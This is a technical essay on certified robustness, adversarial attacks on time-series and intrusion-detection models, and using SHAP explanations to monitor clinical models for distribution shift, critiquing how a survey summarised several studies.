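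Certificates for realistic models often cover only small changes and are slow to compute. Using the best noise level for each radius, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49 per cent of their ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 0.5, but only 12 per cent at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows 100 pixels to change by 25 each on a scale of 0 to 255. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds, so 1,000 images would take about 30 hours on the same graphics processor.

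Smoothing also reduces accuracy. The ImageNet model that did best at a radius of 0.5 classified 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly, while the one that did best at a radius of 3 classified 44 per cent correctly. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users may expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than a certificate provides. They also argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. The warning seems justified, because A's certificate doesn't cover changes longer than 0.155, and the prediction could still be wrong if the model had learned a shortcut.

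### Two studies of time-series models

Di Martino and Delmastro's survey gives two examples of sensitivity analysis that exposed weaknesses in a model. Both come from outside medicine, and the survey describes both results slightly inaccurately.

The survey's first example is a study in which altering the most important part of an input sequence caused a large drop in classification, taken as a sign of sensitivity to noise. In the original paper, *TSViz*, Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues (2018) used a worst-case search. They trained a network to detect anomalies in artificial readings of pressure, temperature and torque, then repeatedly applied the fast gradient sign method to one anomalous sequence, allowing each value to change by up to 0.1. The predicted probability of an anomaly fell from 95.76 to 35.55 per cent.

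The large drop in probability under the attack shows a lack of robustness for that sequence, but it is not evidence about random noise, which the researchers didn't test. The attack lowered the main peak in the data, which the saliency map had highlighted, but by less than they would have expected for such a large drop.

Siddiqui and colleagues also attacked a network that forecasts internet traffic from two inputs, the traffic itself and its rate of change. In the saliency map, the rate of change appeared unimportant. Yet the attack moved the forecast from −0.98 to −0.28 mainly by altering the rate of change. A researcher who had used the map to decide which input to protect would have chosen the wrong one.

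The survey's second example is *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (Hartl, Bachl and colleagues, 2019), a study of networks that detect attacks in internet traffic. Hartl and colleagues conclude that attackers can exploit even relatively unimportant features, whereas the survey says they found that the most important features were also the most likely to cause misclassification.

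Their networks read a connection one packet at a time and were 99.7 and 98.3 per cent accurate on two large datasets. Their worst-case search used realistic limits: an attacker could lengthen or delay packets, but could not shorten them, send them sooner or alter the victim's packets. Even so, the search could disguise about 80 per cent of malicious connections as harmless ones. It also pushed them slightly past the decision boundary, so that random network delays wouldn't undo the attack.

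How little these features mattered depends on the measure. The table shows the accuracy lost when the researchers replaced a feature with random values from the data, and when they removed it from a network trained to cope with missing features.

| Feature | Accuracy lost with random values | Accuracy lost with the feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Packet length | 16.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Time between packets | 2.4 points | 0 points |
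| Destination port | 7.1 points | 2.5 points |

Packet length ranks second of 15 features by the first measure, so the survey's summary is partly right about it. But the time between packets ranks only tenth, and the network barely depends on either feature.

Hartl and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance from its sensitivity. Importance is how much accuracy the model loses without the feature, and sensitivity is how much the feature can change the prediction. A redundant feature, such as a patient's weight recorded in a second unit, can have low importance and high sensitivity.

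This distinction led Hartl and colleagues to a simple defence. They left packet length and timing out of the model, so an attacker had nothing left to alter. Accuracy on complete connections fell only from 99.7 to 99.3 per cent, but accuracy on individual packets fell from 99.1 to 96.7 per cent.

They also tried adversarial training. After a few rounds, their search could no longer disguise many connections for most connection types. This is encouraging, but a different search might still succeed. Their robustness score has a similar weakness. It averages the size of the successful changes for the half of the connections that are easiest to disguise, and is infinite if the search fails on more than half. One type of attack, a port scan against a firewall, received an infinite score even though the search had disguised up to a third of the connections.

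### Impossible inputs

Most forms of sensitivity analysis can produce inputs that would never occur. Simulations often have inputs that a researcher can vary independently, but the features in a patient's record usually depend on one another. Changing them separately can create combinations that were absent from the model's training data, and the model's predictions for those combinations may have little to do with the disease. Scholbeck and colleagues add that Sobol indices are harder to interpret when features are dependent, because there may be more than one way to divide the variance.

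The traffic forecasts have this problem too. The rate of change is calculated from the traffic, so an attacker who can only alter the traffic cannot choose the two independently. The search by Siddiqui and colleagues may therefore have found a weakness that no real traffic could trigger. Hartl and colleagues avoided some unrealistic inputs by restricting what the attacker could change. They also warn that replacing a feature with random values can create "garbage" inputs and greatly exaggerate the feature's importance.

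Scholbeck and colleagues suggest calculating derivatives or elementary effects only where training data is plentiful. Another option is to change related features together. The earlier model computes $6x_1 - 5x_2$ from two identical columns for a patient's weight, and Morris's method gives effects of 6 and −5. If both columns rise by one unit, as they would when a patient gains weight, the output rises by only 1.

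The separate effects can still matter, because a typing error or someone with access to the record could change one weight without changing the other.

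## What can changes in explanations reveal about a model in use?

Hospitals may use a model for years or adopt one that another hospital trained. In either case, the patients and records can differ from those in the training data. Comparing explanations from the same method over time or across sites, alongside the model's accuracy, can help show what has changed.

Comparing a deployed model's explanations over time is probably the best practical use of consistency. If the model, explanation method and baseline stay fixed, any difference between one month's explanations and the next must come from the inputs or from sampling error. A comparison of SHAP with LIME lacks this control because the explanation method changes. Detecting distribution shift, which some researchers count as a matter of "robustness", is also a more modest aim than predicting how a model will cope with noise or an attack.

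### Kidney injury at six health systems

In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a gradient-boosted ensemble from the records of 153,821 hospital stays at one American health system. The model predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours. They then tested it at five other health systems. Di Martino and Delmastro's count of six external sites includes the one that supplied the training data.

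The main measure was the AUC, which reflects how well the model ranks patients by risk. For moderate-to-severe injury, the AUC was 0.81 at the original site and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. Retraining on local records generally helped, and at one site the AUC for injury of any severity rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

Song and colleagues wanted to predict such losses before a hospital adopts a model. They started from the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distribution of a feature at two sites:

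$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(x, x')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(y, y')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the values for two random patients at the first site, $y$ and $y'$ are the values for two at the second, and $\kappa$ measures how similar two values are. If the distributions are the same, the result is zero. The adjusted version gives more weight to features that matter more to the original model, and adds a heavy penalty when the new site doesn't record a feature. This happened with the model's second most important feature, a specific code for the antibiotic vancomycin, because all the other sites coded the drug differently.

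Using the 13 most important features, the adjusted discrepancy had a correlation of 0.95 with the loss of AUC. The fitted line was

$$\text{loss of AUC} = -0.018 + 0.344 \times \text{discrepancy}$$

so a discrepancy of 0.3 predicts a loss of about 0.085. The correlation is probably flattering, because there were only five external sites and the researchers chose 13 features to maximise it. They also repeated the analysis with each site as the source and three types of model. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for 16 of the 18 models, which is reassuring, though all 18 came from the same six health systems.

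However, this measure compares inputs and uses the model's feature importances only as weights. Song and colleagues compared explanations by retraining the model at each site and examining the SHAP values. Creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), body mass index and age were important at every site. But in models without the standard kidney blood tests, higher haemoglobin raised the predicted risk at one site and lowered it at another, though the paper is inconsistent about which site was which.

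Song and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to such differences in risk factors. The SHAP comparison is only suggestive, because each site had its own model and retraining can change explanations even when the data are similar. It doesn't show how the original model's explanations changed when it was used at other sites.

### Emergency admissions before and during the pandemic

A study at Southampton General Hospital in England comes closer to the ideal because it followed one fixed model. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained XGBoost on 40,309 emergency attendances from before the pandemic to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They tested it on 37,367 later attendances from before the first national lockdown and 4,726 from during it. The AUC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 during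 it.

They also calculated SHAP values for each week. Admissions became more common during the pandemic, which would have made the SHAP values larger overall. To correct for this, they divided each patient's absolute SHAP values by their sum, so that each feature's value was its share of the explanation.

The shares rose most for respiration rate, mode of arrival and the "triage discriminator" (a more specific description of the patient's problem), and fell for the two general complaint categories and the number of existing illnesses. Some of these changes had simple causes. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, staff recorded vital signs more often, and the hospital's software at first had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult".

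In the first weeks of March 2020 the AUC had not fallen significantly, although patients' behaviour and the hospital's procedures were already changing. The shares of the three rising features increased before and during the lockdown, so the explanations may have given an earlier warning than the AUC. But the number of attendances and the share of walk-in patients also changed, and the hospital could have tracked those without explanations. Respiration rate had also gained importance in December 2019, perhaps because of influenza, while the model was still performing normally, so a monitor that treated every such rise as a sign of failure would have raised a false alarm.

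The SHAP values showed which changes the model was responding to, which can help someone decide whether to retrain it. However, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) notes that there has been little research on drift in this field.

### Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

Measuring accuracy requires labels, which may arrive months later or never. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that developers can compare data distributions without labels, but that the shifts they find may not affect performance.

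Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, suggest comparing distributions of explanations instead. They calculate SHAP values for new cases and for held-out cases that resemble the training data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them, so there is no sign of a shift. Watson and colleagues used a similar classifier to compare models, but in *Explanation Shift* the model is fixed and the data vary.

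Monitoring SHAP values should work better than monitoring inputs or predictions alone, for two reasons. First, a feature that the model ignores has a SHAP value of zero, so a change in that feature doesn't trigger an alarm. Second, SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a fixed base value, so a prediction can't change unless at least one SHAP value does.

Explanations can also reveal changes that checking each input separately would miss. In one test, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two independent features, then gave the features a correlation of 0.2 without changing either one's distribution. Separate tests of the two inputs detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

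The advantage of monitoring explanations depends on the type of shift. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) measured how closely several monitors tracked the size of a shift. When the correlation between two features gradually increased, explanations scored 0.99, the best monitor of predictions 0.97, and a classifier trained on the raw inputs only 0.18. When the shift was a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data, a simple test of the inputs scored 0.99 and explanations 0.98. These scores do not measure the loss of accuracy, which Mougan and colleagues say their method cannot predict.

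### A false alarm

Suppose a model adds 0.1 to a patient's risk score for each unit of blood glucose. The hospital tests each patient's glucose once, either in the laboratory or with a test strip, and records the two kinds of result as separate features. The feature for the unused test is set to zero, so the two features are strongly negatively correlated. The average glucose level is 6 units.

At first, 80 per cent of patients have the laboratory test. Later the hospital switches to strips for most patients, and the figure falls to 20 per cent.

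| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value, laboratory test (zero baseline) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Average SHAP value, test strip (zero baseline) | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Average contribution of glucose to the score | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two features exchange importance, so a monitor that tracks explanations would raise an alarm. But if both tests are equally accurate, every patient's score and the model's accuracy stay the same, and a monitor that tracks predictions would correctly raise no alarm. Mougan and colleagues give a similar example, in which two features swap ranges and their sum keeps the same distribution.

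The example is realistic. Song and colleagues found that different sites relied on different glucose tests, including a laboratory test and an automated strip.

### When explanations change first

A shift in importance from one feature to another can also be the first stage of a real failure. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) studied this in models that classify graphs, which are networks of connected points. The models could recognise one class from either of two patterns of connections. As the first pattern gradually disappeared, the explanations shifted to the second while the predictions stayed correct. The models failed only when the second pattern disappeared too.

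"Failure" here means the loss of a statistical guarantee that the model's set of possible labels will contain the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. In simulations of four kinds of gradual change, the median warning came 8 to 14.5 steps before failure, where each step is a new batch of graphs. When both patterns collapsed at once, there was no advance warning.

A warning also required the model to have learned a good enough backup. For three of the gradual changes, models with a strong backup gave a median warning of 14 to 29 steps, depending on the change. For the others, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps too late.

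Szandala and Raczkowski then introduced an artificial two-stage change into real networks of Bitcoin transactions. The explanation monitor gave a median warning of 27 steps, with no false alarms in 15 unchanged streams. Two monitors that didn't use explanations gave slightly longer warnings, of 30 and 32 steps, but raised false alarms in three and two of the 15 streams, respectively. The same data include a real event, the sudden closure of a darknet market, after which the model became much worse at recognising illicit transactions. No monitor that worked without labels gave a warning of this decline.

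Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose an index for following explanations over time. For each batch $t$, they take the median SHAP value $F_t$ of one feature and compare it with a forecast $\hat{F}_t$ based on earlier batches. Over $T$ batches, the index is

$$\text{TCI} = 1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2 + r_t^2}, \qquad r_t = \frac{F_t - \hat{F}_t}{s}$$

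where $s$ is the typical spread of the values and $\tau$ sets the sensitivity. An index of 1 means that every batch matched its forecast. Because the forecast follows gradual trends, the index mainly penalises sudden or erratic changes.

They tested it on simulated data in which three kinds of disturbance recurred. XGBoost's AUC was at least 0.95 in all nine test periods. The explanations for one feature departed most from their forecasts in three periods when the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99. The three lowest AUCs, 0.95 to 0.96, each came one period before one of these departures. In this simulation, the index would have been a poor indicator of when AUC fell. A live monitor would also have to estimate $s$ differently, because the formula uses the whole series, including batches that have not yet arrived.

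### A missed failure

Suppose a model predicts that a hospital will admit any patient who takes more than 20 breaths a minute. Of 1,000 patients, 600 take 20 or fewer, 250 take between 21 and 25, and 150 take more than 25. At first the hospital's decisions match the model's predictions exactly. Then the hospital runs short of beds and admits only patients who take more than 25. The model is now wrong about 250 patients, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

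Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If nothing else changes, the model's predictions and explanations stay the same, because they depend only on the model and the patient's record.

| Change | Each input separately | Predictions | Explanations | Does accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature the model ignores shifts | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No |
| Two features that the model multiplies become correlated | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Not necessarily |
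| The hospital switches glucose tests | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No |
| The hospital admits fewer patients | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Yes |

Only the outcomes can reveal the last change, and some measures don't detect it. If the model uses the breathing rate as its score, the AUC stays at 1 because the patients the hospital admits still have the highest rates.

Once outcomes are available, the hospital can train a new model and compare its explanations with those of the old one. Mougan Navarro gives an example in which two features swap their effects on the outcome, and the attributions of a retrained linear model swap too. Comparing retrained models, as in the kidney study, can reveal this kind of difference, but it requires labels from every site.

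Duckworth and colleagues also argue that if accuracy falls while the SHAP values stay the same, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This is a sensible first guess, but they acknowledge that they cannot formally detect concept drift. An average SHAP value can also hide changes that affect individual patients.

### Stable explanations and unstable predictions

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested more directly whether consistent explanations indicate stability. They added random noise to the inputs of random forests and XGBoost models and compared the leading SHAP features before and after. For a random forest on artificial data, Gaussian noise reduced the AUC from 0.947 to 0.846, but the top five features and their order did not change. Zafar and colleagues warn that such stability "should not be mistaken for robustness".

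They also perturbed the age and race features in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The false positive rate of a random forest rose from 38 to 70 per cent for the protected group and from 10 to 36 per cent for the other group. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the perturbation, so someone who monitored only those features would have had no reason to check age.

Their proposed remedy combines SHAP with a simple decision tree that imitates the model, a test for changes in the inputs, and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. It recommended an audit in every experiment, including one in which noise left the AUC almost unchanged. They included no undisturbed data as a control, so it is hard to know how often the system would raise false alarms.

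These results limit how far a monitor can be relied on, but monitoring still has better support than inferring robustness from agreement among explanations. Duckworth and colleagues compared changes in explanations with measured performance on the same patients, which a consistency check does not do, so readers can see how closely the two moved together. Monitoring also has a narrower purpose, which is to detect distribution shift across many cases, and it does not test resistance to attack. The Southampton hospital had roughly 1,500 emergency attendances a week, so an attacker who altered one patient's record would change a feature's average share of the explanations by less than a tenth of a percentage point.
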